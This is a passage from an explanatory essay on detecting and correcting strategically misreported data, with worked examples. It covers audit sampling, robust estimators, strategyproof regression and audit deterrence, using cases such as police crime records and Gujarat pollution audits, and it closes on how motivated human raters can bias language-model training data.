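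Chang and colleagues showed that the insurers can still be ranked by estimating what each would have reported for the same people. If one insurer would report diabetes for 12% of the same group and another for 9%, the first is ranked as less deterred from exaggerating. This assumes that exaggeration explains the whole difference, so an insurer that is better at finding real diabetes can be mistaken for one that exaggerates more. Zapzalka and colleagues can estimate an actual misreporting rate because they have honest data for comparison.

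Chang and colleagues tested the ranking on simulated data with 20 reporters. When the reporters served very different populations, auditing the top seven in their best ranking caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for an anomaly detector. When the populations were alike, the anomaly detector did at least as well. The researchers also ranked American states by how readily doctors in traditional Medicare diagnosed diabetes, and compared the ranking with 104 state statistics. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit healthcare, which fits the theory, but only one of the five was statistically significant. With 104 comparisons, chance alone would produce about five significant results.

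### What a training set needs

Most of these methods require a developer to know who supplied each record. Without that, nobody can add up a doctor's hours, follow a governor's figures over time or compare insurers. The developer also needs to know when rewards changed, and needs an outcome that reporters don't control. For example, police records could include later insurance claims for stolen property, and loan applications could include tax records.

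A common way to audit labels is to look for those that disagree with a model's confident predictions. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used this method to estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. The method works well for scattered mistakes, but if officers record 70% of one kind of burglary as theft, the model learns to predict theft, and the method would flag the 30% recorded correctly as errors.

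Work on data provenance, the record of where data came from, comes closer to providing what these tests need. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes that dataset creators state who collected the data and how they were paid. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2025) traces the sources, creators and licences of nearly 4,000 public datasets. Both describe whole datasets, but the tests need each record linked to its reporter and to what that reporter stood to gain at the time. Insurers and police forces usually know who made each entry, so developers who use their records could ask for coded identifiers that group entries by reporter without revealing names.

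## Can a sound model be estimated from misreported data?

A developer who has found signs of misreporting still has to correct for it. Suppose a city learns that its police downgrade serious incidents. To train a sound model on the records, developers need to know how many incidents were downgraded and where, which they can't learn from the reports.

### What the reports can't reveal

The recorded rate of 12% in police area A could have come from many combinations of true rate and hidden share, so any correction needs an extra assumption or outside data. More reports won't reveal which combination is right. Statisticians often assume that monthly crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If a district averages 100 burglaries a month and records each with a probability of 60%, its recorded counts follow the same Poisson distribution as those of a district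 that averages 60 burglaries and records them all.

Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, faced this problem with tuberculosis in Brazil. Their model also can't by itself determine whether a feature affects the disease or the reporting. In the police example, if recorded burglary falls wherever a commander is up for promotion, those commanders may be preventing burglaries or hiding them, and the analyst has to decide which to assume.

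Stoner and colleagues added a prior, a statement of which average reporting rates are plausible before looking at the counts. For Brazil, they could base this on the World Health Organization's estimate that the country detected 84 to 91% of its cases in the years they studied. If a new bonus has given officials a reason to misreport, such evidence may not exist, and the prior will largely determine the estimate. From 60 recorded burglaries, an analyst would estimate 75 actual burglaries if they assumed that 80% were recorded, or 100 if they assumed 60%.

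Mielke and Christiansen (2023), in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, prove that in a standard epidemic model even a constant level of under-reporting can't be worked out from the usual data. Although an outbreak slows as people become immune, the shape of the curve isn't enough to show how many people caught the disease. Researchers need other data, such as antibody tests on blood donors or a large random sample of the population.

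### Medians, trimming and the breakdown point

Robust statistics deals with data in which some records are badly wrong. In a model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the records come from the mixture

(1 − *ε*) · *F* + *ε* · *G*,

where *F* is the distribution of interest, *ε* is the share of bad records, and *G* can be any distribution at all. The analyst assumes something about *F*, for example that it is a normal distribution, but nothing about *G*.

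A reporter can move a mean as far as they like by misreporting a single record. An estimator's *breakdown point* is the share of bad data beyond which misreports can move it arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean and 50% for the median. A *trimmed mean* that drops 10% of values at each end has a breakdown point of 10%.

An estimator can be badly biased well before it breaks down. If 20% of reports are false and far too high, and the honest ones follow a normal distribution, the median of all reports is about 0.3 standard deviations above the honest median. If 40% are false, the gap is almost one standard deviation.

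Robust methods can do worse than a plain average when the share of false reports exceeds their breakdown point. Suppose ten districts all grow by 5%, but six of them report 7%. The median report is 7%, while the average is 6.2%, which is closer to the true rate.

| Estimate | Three districts report 7% | Seven districts report 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Trimmed mean, without the two highest and two lowest | 5.3% | 6.7% |
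| Median | 5% | 7% |

Trimming improves the estimate when three districts exaggerate, but when seven do, it removes the honest reports because those are now the outliers. Robust methods therefore work better in a case like Chicago's, where staff cheated in about one classroom in twenty, than in a payment system that gives every insurer the same reason to add diagnoses.

Records with many features need more elaborate methods. Suppose false records shift the median of each of 100 features by only 0.1 standard deviations. If the features are unrelated, the combined error is √100 × 0.1, or one standard deviation. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a remedy from earlier work. An algorithm finds the direction in which the records vary most and, if they vary more than honest records plausibly could, removes the records responsible.

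When a quarter of the records are false, the best of these methods estimate the average to within a constant multiple of *σ*, the standard deviation of the honest records, however many features each record has. This protects against large lies but not modest ones. If true growth varies between districts with a standard deviation of 2 points, the guarantee allows an error of about 2 points, so the full effect of a 2-point exaggeration could remain in the estimate.

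### When most of the records are false

If half of the records are false, they can be a shifted copy of the honest half, and no algorithm can tell which half is honest. Charikar and colleagues avoid this problem by returning a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. If a share *α* of the records is honest, their algorithm for estimating an average returns about 1/*α* candidates. The algorithm can separate out false records that would move the answer far, because they look different enough from the honest ones, and the false records that remain have little effect.

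The developer then uses a few verified records to choose from the list. In the example where seven of the ten districts exaggerate, the candidates might be 5% and 7%, and checking one district would be enough. In general, the number of verified records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The guarantee is loose. At least one candidate is within a constant multiple of

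*σ* · √(log(2/*α*)/*α*)

of the true average. With 30% of records honest, the expression is about 2.5 times *σ*. The ten districts are easy to separate because their true growth doesn't vary at all. If it varied by 2 points, the possible error would be 5 points or more, and the list might not distinguish a 2-point exaggeration from the truth. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that inaccurate lists also spoil the answer that a developer picks from them with trusted data, and looks for ways to produce more accurate lists.

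Yes-or-no labels are even harder to learn from. In Charikar and colleagues' example of a linear classifier, the guarantee is too weak to be useful, because a model that predicts 50% for every case might also satisfy it. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) obtains a useful guarantee for rules that answer "yes" when a weighted sum of features passes a threshold. This guarantee holds even if most of the crowd workers who supply the labels are malicious, as long as the rest are right more often than not on every question and the developer has some verified labels.

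All of this work assumes that an honest minority exists. If all ten districts add two points, 5% won't be on the list.

### Inverting a known error rate

A developer who knows how often reporters hide events and how often they invent them can undo the average effect. If reporters hide a share *r* of true events and record a share *s* of non-events as events, the formula for the recorded rate can be solved for the true one:

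true rate = (recorded rate − *s*) / (1 − *r* − *s*).

In police area A, officers downgrade 40% of serious incidents and invent none, so the recorded rate of 12% is 60% of the true rate. Dividing 12% by 0.6 gives the true rate, 20%. Epidemiologists use this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. When labels have more than two categories, the error rates form a table called a transition matrix, which analysts invert to make the correction.

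The result can be very sensitive to the assumed rates. In the earlier example of clinics that add a diagnosis to 2% of healthy patients' records, the recorded rate is 3.96% and the true rate is 2%. An analyst who assumes that the clinics add it to only 1% will estimate the true rate at 2.99%, about 50% too high. If *r* and *s* add up to nearly 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so a small error in either rate causes a very large error in the result.

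One way to estimate the rates is to audit some records. Another is to use *anchor points*, cases whose true label is practically certain. For example, if a hospital treated someone for a gunshot wound, the incident was serious, so the share of such incidents that officers recorded as minor is an estimate of *r*. Vishnubhatla and colleagues cite a method that uses cases with very confident predictions instead of perfect anchor points.

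Anchor points can mislead when people misreport for a reward, because the cases that are easiest to classify are often the hardest to falsify. Officers might downgrade only 10% of shootings, which leave hospital records, but 40% of all serious incidents. If 12% of recorded incidents were serious, a developer who used the rate for shootings would correct that share to 13.3%, when the true share is 20%.

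Correcting everyone's data with the same error rate can also make comparisons worse. Suppose areas A and B have equal numbers of incidents, and a fifth of the incidents in each area are serious. A's officers downgrade 40% of their serious incidents and B's downgrade none, so the recorded rates are 12% in A and 20% in B. Across both areas, 20% of serious incidents are hidden. Dividing both recorded rates by 0.8 to correct for this gives 15% and 25%. The overall average is now correct, but the false gap between the areas has grown from 8 percentage points to 10.

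Misreporting rates can also change over time. If A's commander comes under less pressure and officers hide 20% of serious incidents instead of 40%, the recorded rate rises to 16%. The old correction turns this into 26.7%, so the model estimates a large increase in serious incidents when officers are only hiding fewer of them.

### Auditing a random sample

In an *audit sample*, auditors determine the true values of a random subset of records, at some cost. If 20% of incidents in area A are serious, an audit of 400 of its records will find about 80 serious ones. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/400), or 2.0 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 24%.

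The developer also has a very large number of unaudited reports, and these contain useful information even though they are biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for combining a small set of trusted values with many cheap ones. They had a machine-learning model's predictions in mind as the cheap values, but the method makes no assumption about how accurate those values are, so police reports can take their place. The estimate is

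average of all reports + average of (truth − report) in the audit.

In area A, the reports average 12%. Auditors find that officers downgraded a serious incident in about 8% of the audited records, so the estimate is 12% + 8% = 20%. With so many reports, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 8% correction. Its standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92/400), or about 1.4 points. An audit alone would need about 870 records to be as precise.

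Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula for prediction-powered inference (PPI) is identical to one that survey statisticians published in the 1970s. Angelopoulos and colleagues had also noted this connection, and their paper extends the approach to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

The developer could instead estimate *r* from the 400 audited records and then invert it, but the standard error would be about 1.8 points. Inversion estimates *r* from only the 80 or so audited records that turn out to be serious, while the audit correction uses all 400. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for language models that grade other models' answers. It proves that the audit correction has the smaller variance in large samples, and the correction also did better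 in the paper's simulations.

Reports help less when many of them are false. In the clinic example, about half of the recorded diagnoses are invented. An audit of 4,000 records alone has a standard error of 0.22 points, and adding the reports with the simple correction hardly reduces it. A refined version of the correction gives the reports less weight when they correlate poorly with the truth. With the best weight, about one half, the standard error falls to 0.16 points.

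The weight has to be estimated, and in a small audit the estimation error can outweigh the benefit. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the correlation between the reported and true values must be at least 1/√(*n* − 2) to avoid this, where *n* is the number of audited records. The minimum is 0.05 for an audit of 400 records and 0.35 for an audit of ten.

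### Correcting a model as well as an average

Applying one average correction to every group leaves the differences between groups wrong. If areas A and B are equally large and the developer audits them together, the average correction is 4 points. Adding it to both areas gives 16% for A and 24% for B, when both should be 20%. Mozer shows that the error in the difference between two groups equals the difference between their true corrections, and that a larger audit does not reduce it.

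The developer can avoid this by estimating a separate correction for each area, but that takes more audited records. With 200 from each area, the standard error for A is about 1.9 points. If a city had 50 areas like A and auditors checked only eight records in each, the standard error for each area would be almost 10 points. Mozer suggests borrowing survey statisticians' methods for deciding how many records to check in each group. These methods generally assign more checks to groups where the errors vary most.

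For regression models, Angelopoulos and colleagues correct the equations that determine the coefficients. Ordinary logistic regression chooses coefficients so that, for every feature *x*, the average of *x* times the predicted probability equals the average of *x* times the label. With false labels, the developer estimates the second average as

average of (*x* × report) over all records + average of (*x* × (truth − report)) in the audit.

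If *x* is 1 for area A and 0 for area B, the second term counts only the incidents that officers hid in A. The model therefore learns the right rate for each area, apart from sampling error. It can still be wrong about differences that its features don't capture, for example if officers downgrade more at night and the model ignores the time of day. The main theorem covers linear and logistic regression but not neural networks, whose training problem isn't convex.

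The auditors also have to choose records at random, or at least know how likely each record was to be chosen. If they check only suspicious files, misreporting will be more common in their sample than in the reports overall, and adding their average correction to all the reports will overstate serious crime. Reporters must not know in advance which records auditors will check. Officers who knew could report those incidents honestly and keep downgrading the rest, and the estimated correction would be zero. The simplest protection is to draw the sample after the reports are in.

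### When the auditors misreport

Audits can be misreported too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. A developer who treated these audits as the truth and corrected the data to match them would have ended up with a figure that was far too low.

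Corrupt audits can also make an estimate look more precise. Suppose the auditors in area A overlook half of the downgraded incidents. They find errors in 4% of records instead of 8%, so the corrected rate is 16% instead of the true 20%. The standard error falls from 1.4 points to 1.0, and the 95% confidence interval, about 14% to 18%, excludes the true rate. Checking more records with the same auditors would only narrow the interval around 16%.

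Trusted labels are sometimes too expensive or impossible to obtain. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes using several imperfect measurements instead. This is promising when the measurements have different sources of error, but reporters with the same incentive often make the same errors. For example, three officers who misclassify incidents by accident will often disagree, which shows that some of them are wrong, but if all three follow a commander's instruction to downgrade incidents, their reports will agree and could be mistaken for accurate ones.

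### Proxies and neighbours

Two recent methods try to correct reports without any audit. Vishnubhatla and colleagues use independent checks, which they call proxies. In their study of reported disaster losses in American counties, the proxies were satellite data on changes such as built-up land turning into water. One neural network summarises what the proxies indicate about the damage, and a second scores each county for bias that the summary can't explain. The researchers then match each high-scoring county with low-scoring ones that had similar damage, and use the average difference in reported losses as their estimate of the bias.

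They tested the method by adding artificial bias to data from two real experiments, one on health insurance and the other on job training. With a true bias of 10, the estimates on the insurance data were about 7.5 to 7.8. Subtracting them would leave more than a fifth of the bias in place, though the paper calls them accurate. On the job-training data, the estimates were 6.5 to 7.6, and a simpler method that ignored the proxies came closer, at 12.0.

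Biases of this size are also unrealistic, since they are measured in standard deviations of the outcome. The smallest bias tested, one standard deviation, is more plausible for misreporting. But the method estimated it at 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations, so subtracting the estimate would turn an exaggeration of one standard deviation into an understatement of 0.5 to 0.9.

The results for real disasters are harder to judge because nobody knows the true losses. The paper measures bias by the absolute difference between matched counties. That difference would average more than zero even if every county reported honestly, because similar disasters don't cause identical losses. The paper is also inconsistent about which type of disaster has the worst bias, naming floods in the text and wildfires in a caption.

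The matching step needs some counties that report honestly. If all of them overstated their losses by the same amount, the matched counties would show no difference. If they all overstated by at least 10% and some by 30%, the method could at best detect how much more some counties overstated than others.

Wu and colleagues assume instead that similar reporters misreport at similar rates. They connect neighbouring police districts, or states with similar characteristics, in a graph. They also assume that a formula based on features such as population and income predicts the logarithm of the true count. The analyst must specify whether reporters hide events or invent them. The algorithm estimates true counts and misreporting rates that together match the reports, keeping the rates similar between connected reporters and the counts close to the formula's predictions.

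The algorithm can recover the true counts even when everyone misreports, but only because Wu and colleagues exclude an intercept, a constant that raises or lowers every prediction, from the formula. With an intercept, doubling every true count and halving every reporting rate would fit the data equally well, so there would be no way to tell which answer was right. Excluding it amounts to assuming that a district with a value of zero for every feature has one incident, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. Developers will rarely have grounds for this assumption, and they can't test it with the reports.

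In simulations where reporters exaggerated by 30 or 40% on average, the corrected counts were off by about 2 to 11%. The simulated counts followed the kind of formula the method assumes, so this was a favourable test.

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to about 580,000 emergency calls in Atlanta and to reports of side effects from COVID-19 vaccines. In Atlanta, it estimated less under-reporting in prosperous areas, as they expected. For the vaccines, the corrected rates of side effects were similar across states, which they also considered plausible. They didn't check either result against true counts, so the results don't show how accurate the corrections were.

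### Comparing the methods

If trustworthy auditors can check a few hundred records chosen at random, the audit correction is usually the best choice, because the developer doesn't need to know why reporters lie, how many do, or in which direction. Proxies and assumptions about similar reporters are more useful for deciding where to audit than for replacing the audit.

| Method | Main assumption | Trusted data needed | When most reporters lie in the same way |
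|---|---|---|---|
| Prior on the reporting rate | The prior is roughly right | None, though the prior needs evidence | As accurate as the prior |
| Median or trimmed mean | Most records are honest | None | Moves towards the false value |
| Removing outliers in many dimensions | Most records are honest, and their spread is limited | None | May remove the honest records |
| Learning with an untrusted majority | A known minimum share of records is honest | A few verified records | Can work against large lies if an honest minority remains |
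| Inverting an error rate | The rate is right for each group and period | An audit or near-certain cases | Works if the rate is right |
| Audit correction | Auditors are honest and choose records at random | Often hundreds of records, and more to compare groups | Works |
| Proxy-guided correction | Reporters can't affect the proxies, and some report honestly | An independent proxy | Detects only differences between reporters |
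| Graph-based correction | Similar reporters misreport alike, and the features fix the true level | None | Depends on an assumption that the reports can't test |

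## Can the system be designed so that lying does not pay?

Audits, medians and the other corrections are meant to undo the effect of false reports. The alternative is to change the rules so that reporters have no reason to lie. If reporters care about what the model predicts, a different estimator may be enough. If they gain from the reported number itself, no estimator will help, and somebody has to check the records or stop rewarding the number.

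### Why the median resists exaggeration

Suppose three parties hold the values 2, 4 and 9, and each wants the estimate to be as close as possible to its own value. If the estimate is the mean, honest reports give 5, but the third party can move the mean to 9 by reporting 21. If the estimate is the median, honest reports give 4, and the third party can't improve on that, because any report above 4 leaves the median at 4 and any report below 4 lowers it. Similarly, the first party can't lower the median by misreporting, and the second has no reason to misreport because the median already equals its value.

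The median is therefore *strategyproof*, meaning that no participant gains by reporting falsely, whatever the others report. It is also *group strategyproof*, which means that a group can't coordinate its lies so that one member gains and none loses. The median is slightly less accurate than the mean. The three values' squared distances from the median add up to 29, compared with 26 from the mean.

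Developers have few other strategyproof rules to choose from. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) cites a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin about rules that turn *n* reports into one number and treat all parties alike. Every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of the reports and *n* + 1 fixed values the designer chose in advance. For example, with three parties and all four fixed values set to 6, the answer is 6 whatever the parties report, so the rule is strategyproof but useless.

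Most estimators in use are not strategyproof. Hossain and Shah proved that for a broad class of them, including least squares, there is a single outcome at which nobody wants to change their report, if parties can exaggerate only within limits. If the three parties can report only values from 0 to 10, they end up reporting 0, 2 and 10. The mean is then 4, the same as the honest median, so the estimate is reasonable. But all three records are false, and a developer who later trained a model on them would be using the wrong values.

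### Fitting a line

In regression, each party has a feature that everyone can see and a label that only the party knows. It wants the model's prediction for its case to be close to its true label. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, proved that if each party holds one record, choosing the model with the smallest total *absolute* error is group strategyproof, given a suitable rule for breaking ties. This holds for any convex class of functions, including linear models. The usual method, which minimises *squared* error, gives someone a reason to lie on some datasets, except in trivial cases such as a model that can fit every point perfectly.

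The reason is the same as for the median. Under squared error, a point pulls harder on the line the further away it is, so a party that is unhappy with its prediction can move the line by exaggerating. Under absolute error, every point above the line pulls equally hard. A party can change its pull only by moving its report to the other side of the line, which moves the prediction away from the value it wants.

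Chen, Podimata and colleagues showed that absolute error keeps this property when the developer gives records different weights or adds a convex penalty on complex models, as many developers do. They also found a second family of strategyproof methods. With one feature, the developer splits the records into two groups, one with low values of the feature and one with high values, then picks the line whose median error is zero in each group. With *d* features, the method needs *d* + 1 groups, and a flat boundary must be able to separate any of them from the others. It is unknown whether a developer with two or more features can always form such groups without leaving out most of the data.

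A strategyproof method can lose more accuracy than in the example with three values. Chen and colleagues proved that with four or more parties, there are datasets on which no strategyproof method can guarantee less than twice the squared error of least squares. In their proof, all parties but one hold a value of zero, and the last has a feature value far from the rest. Least squares predicts half of what this party reports, so the party can get the prediction it wants by doubling its report. A strategyproof method must either follow the report exactly or stop responding to it, and at some values either choice doubles the squared error. For least absolute error, they guarantee only that the squared error is at most *n* times the minimum, where *n* is the number of parties.

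### Parties with many records, and outside advice

Least absolute error is no longer strategyproof when a party controls several records. Suppose party A holds 0, 0 and 10, party B holds 10 and 10, and the developer wants a single estimate. Each party wants the smallest total absolute error on its own records. Least absolute error selects the median of all five records, which is 10, and A's error is 20. If A reports its 10 as a 0, the median falls to 0 and A's error falls to 10.

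Dekel and colleagues prevent this by replacing each party's records with copies of that party's own median. A's records become three zeros, the estimate is 0, and A can't gain by lying. The total error is now 30, whereas an estimate of 10 would have given 20. In general, this method's total error is at most three times the minimum, and no deterministic strategyproof method without payments can guarantee a smaller multiple.

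Payments allow the developer to keep the more accurate estimate. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which economists first developed for auctions, each party pays for the loss that its report causes the others. Take the mean of 2, 4 and 9 again, and suppose that each unit of squared error costs a party $1. The third party's honest report moves the mean from 3 to 5 and raises the others' combined loss from $2 to $10, so it pays $8. With its own loss of $16, its total cost is $24. Reporting 21 would move the mean to 9 and cut its own loss to zero, but the others would lose $74, so it would pay $72. The scheme works only if the developer can charge reporters, and groups can still gain by colluding.

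The developer may also have a rough idea of the answer from elsewhere. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, add copies of this outside estimate to the data before taking the median. In the example with A and B, adding three copies of 10 moves the estimate from 0 back to 10. More copies help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong:

| Copies of the advice per record | Largest total error if the advice is right | Largest total error if the advice is wrong |
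|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times the minimum | 3 times the minimum |
| One third | 2 times | 5 times |
| Three fifths | 1.5 times | 9 times |

There is a proof that no deterministic strategyproof method for estimating a single number offers a better trade-off. Advice helps much less with yes-or-no labels. When the developer has to choose among three or more ways of labelling the same cases, any deterministic method that benefits much from good advice can do arbitrarily badly with wrong advice. The advice must also come from a source that the reporters can't influence.

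### Reporters these results don't cover

These theorems all assume that each party wants the fitted model to be right about its own case. A governor who earns a bonus for each point of reported growth doesn't care about the model and, like the commander judged on recorded burglaries, gains by misreporting under any estimator. An insurer cares about the model but wants the highest prediction, whether or not it is accurate. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) similarly distinguishes people who use a recommendation system, who want correct predictions, from loan applicants, who want favourable ones.

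Some cases fall in between. Dekel and colleagues give the example of Zara, a fashion chain that predicted each store's weekly demand partly from its manager's requests. Managers' pay depended heavily on their own store's sales, and researchers believed that managers often asked for more than they needed when a popular item was scarce. A strategyproof method would at best get these managers to report how much stock they want, which may be more than they expect to sell. Raters who want a chatbot to hold certain views fit the assumption better, and researchers have therefore designed strategyproof versions of RLHF.

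### When audits deter

An official who gains from the reported number will stop lying only if false reports cost more than they earn. Suppose a false record earns an official *g*. Auditors check each record with probability *p*, recognise a false one with probability *q*, and impose a penalty *F*. On average, the false record earns

*g* − *pqF*,

so lying doesn't pay if *F* is greater than *g*/(*pq*). If a false record is worth $1,000 and auditors check a fifth of the records without missing anything, the penalty has to exceed $5,000. If they miss half of the false records they check, it has to exceed $10,000. When officials must also give back the gain if caught, the minimum penalties fall to $4,000 and $9,000.

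A fixed penalty works poorly against someone who can falsify many records. Suppose that anyone caught even once loses a job worth $10,000, and auditors check a fifth of the records. One false record earns $1,000 but costs $2,000 on average. Ten false records earn $10,000, but the chance of getting caught rises only to 89%, so they cost about $8,900 on average. The penalty deters occasional lying but not systematic lying, which is worse for a model. Penalties that grow with the number of false records avoid this problem.

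Weak penalties still reduce exaggeration, but they may not fix a ranking. In the earlier example, a governor who gains *w* for each reported point exaggerates by *w*/*c*. An expected penalty of *f* per false point lowers this to (*w* − *f*)/*c*. If every governor faces the same penalty and all of them still exaggerate, each exaggerates by *f*/*c* fewer points. The gap between governors who are up for promotion and the rest stays the same, as does the error in a regression slope. To correct the slope, auditors would have to check most often where the reward is largest.

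### The pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a reform of the Indian audits in which plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. They worked with the state regulator and 473 industrial plants in 2009 and 2010. At about half of the plants, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was often less than an honest audit cost.
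- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The reform cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants in the reformed group, so the difference doesn't come from choosing more honest auditors.

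The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The researchers measured emissions in a separate survey about six months after the last audit, so the fall probably wasn't due to plants running their pollution controls only on audit days, which both groups knew in advance.

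Because the experiment tested all the changes as a package, it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution in the reformed group was already higher in the first year, when auditors faced no stated penalty for errors, though they may have feared losing future work. It jumped another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but its timing was not randomized. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimated that honest measurement cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while their average pay rose by only 21,000.

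False reporting didn't stop entirely. For particulate matter, 39% of the reformed auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat checks. A model trained on the reformed audits would still underestimate pollution, though by much less than before.

### A scoring rule that expects gaming

When people change their data to get a better score, the developer can choose a scoring rule that accounts for how they will react to it. Most of the theory assumes that the developer knows what it costs people to change their data, as Podimata notes. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) measured these costs in a field experiment in Kenya.

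Suppose a rule pays *β* for each unit of some behaviour *x*, such as making phone calls, and changing *x* by *m* units costs a person *cm*²/2. The person will add *β*/*c* units. Ordinary regression chooses *β* as if *x* were fixed. The researchers instead choose the intercept *α* and the slope *β* to minimise the average of

(*y* − *α* − *β*(*x* + *β*/*c*))²,

where *y* is the label. If *c* is the same for everyone, only the intercept has to change, as with the governors' exaggeration. If *c* varies for reasons unrelated to the label, gaming adds noise, and the best rule puts less weight on behaviour that is easy to change. It can put *more* weight on such behaviour if the people it is meant to reward find it easiest to change.

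The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the app paid people for a specific behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to measure how easily they could change that behaviour. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls were easier to change than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

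Later, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a standard scoring rule or one designed to account for gaming, and showed some people exactly how their rule worked. For income, the standard rule rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and penalised outgoing texts. The adjusted rule dropped incoming texts and gave outgoing texts much less weight.

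When people could see the rule, the adjusted version's typical error in predicting income was $3.48, 5% lower than the standard version's $3.68. When the rule was secret, the two errors were almost equal. Across all the outcomes that Björkegren and colleagues tested, publishing the rule made the standard version 17% less accurate and the adjusted version 6% less accurate. They estimate that replacing a secret standard rule with a public adjusted one lowers accuracy by less than 8%, a modest loss for letting people know how an algorithm judges them.

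These figures are uncertain. The income comparison with a visible rule uses only 164 weekly observations, and phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income to begin with. Larger rewards would probably produce more gaming.

Simpler approaches did worse in the simulations. Ignoring every behaviour that people could easily change removed useful information, sometimes so much that predictions got worse. Retraining the standard rule after each round of gaming brought its accuracy close to the adjusted rule's after about four rounds, but its accuracy then began to fall again.

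Most of the gaming in this experiment was genuine modification, since people did make the extra calls. The same algebra would apply to applicants who overstate their income, but the developer would need to know how easily they can lie. Researchers can pay people to send texts and observe the response, but they can't reasonably pay police officers to falsify records. The method also requires honest labels, so it can't correct a model trained on officers' false ones. If a rule lowers everyone's score to allow for gaming, people who don't game it will get scores that are too low, like the honest insurers in a payment model fitted to all insurers' records.

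### Taking the reward off the number

Auditors in Gujarat received a flat fee, so they earned the same whether they reported clean or dirty air, while the plants still faced penalties for polluting. Automated air monitors in China similarly removed local officials' control over the readings without changing what the central government demanded of them. This approach works best when the person who measures a result isn't the one responsible for it.

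Police officers both prevent burglaries and record them, so removing a reward for low burglary figures could also weaken prevention. Suppose a governor can raise reported growth by *e* points through real improvements, at a cost of *ke*²/2, or by *v* points through exaggeration, at a cost of *cv*²/2. A bonus of *w* per reported point then produces *w*/*k* points of real growth and *w*/*c* points of false growth. With *w* = 4, *k* = 2 and *c* = 4, real growth rises by two points and the governor reports three. Halving the bonus halves both parts, so a third of the reported gain is still false. Abolishing the bonus eliminates the exaggeration but also the two points of real growth. Audits that raise *c* to 8 would halve the exaggeration without changing real growth.

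How much is lost by weakening a reward depends on how much real effort the reward produces. Serious crime didn't fall when American police departments adopted Compstat, so those departments might have lost little by judging commanders less on recorded crime.

A city could judge commanders on a survey of victims instead. If it interviewed 10,000 residents spread evenly over 19 districts, as in Bogotá, it would have about 526 answers per district. Where 5% of residents had suffered a burglary, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 7%. The city could use the survey to train a citywide model, but a commander couldn't tell from it whether burglary in one district fell from 5% to 4% last year.

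Another option is to collect separate figures for training and promise never to use them to judge the people who supply them. American law protects census answers in a similar way. In the Kenyan study, the income labels came from a survey that people completed before the app offered money for looking rich. The promise also limits how the developer can use the model. If the city used the model's predictions to decide which commanders to promote, their officers would again have a reason to misreport.

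People with nothing at stake may also become careless. An auditor on a flat fee could collect it and invent a reading, which is why the Gujarat reform needed repeat checks. When nobody can establish the right rating, as with many chatbot answers, developers can try peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their ratings relate statistically to those of other raters.

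## How can raters with motives of their own bias a language model?

Nobody can check a rating against an outside fact, so it helps to know why a rater might give a false one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Each kind of rater affects the data differently.

### What each motive does to the data

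A rater who earns a fixed sum per task can earn more by reading less. If the rater clicks at random, the damage is mild. Suppose honest raters pick the better of two answers 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2 points in the reward model. If 30% of all picks are random clicks, the better answer is picked 77% of the time and still scores higher, though its lead shrinks to 1.2 points.

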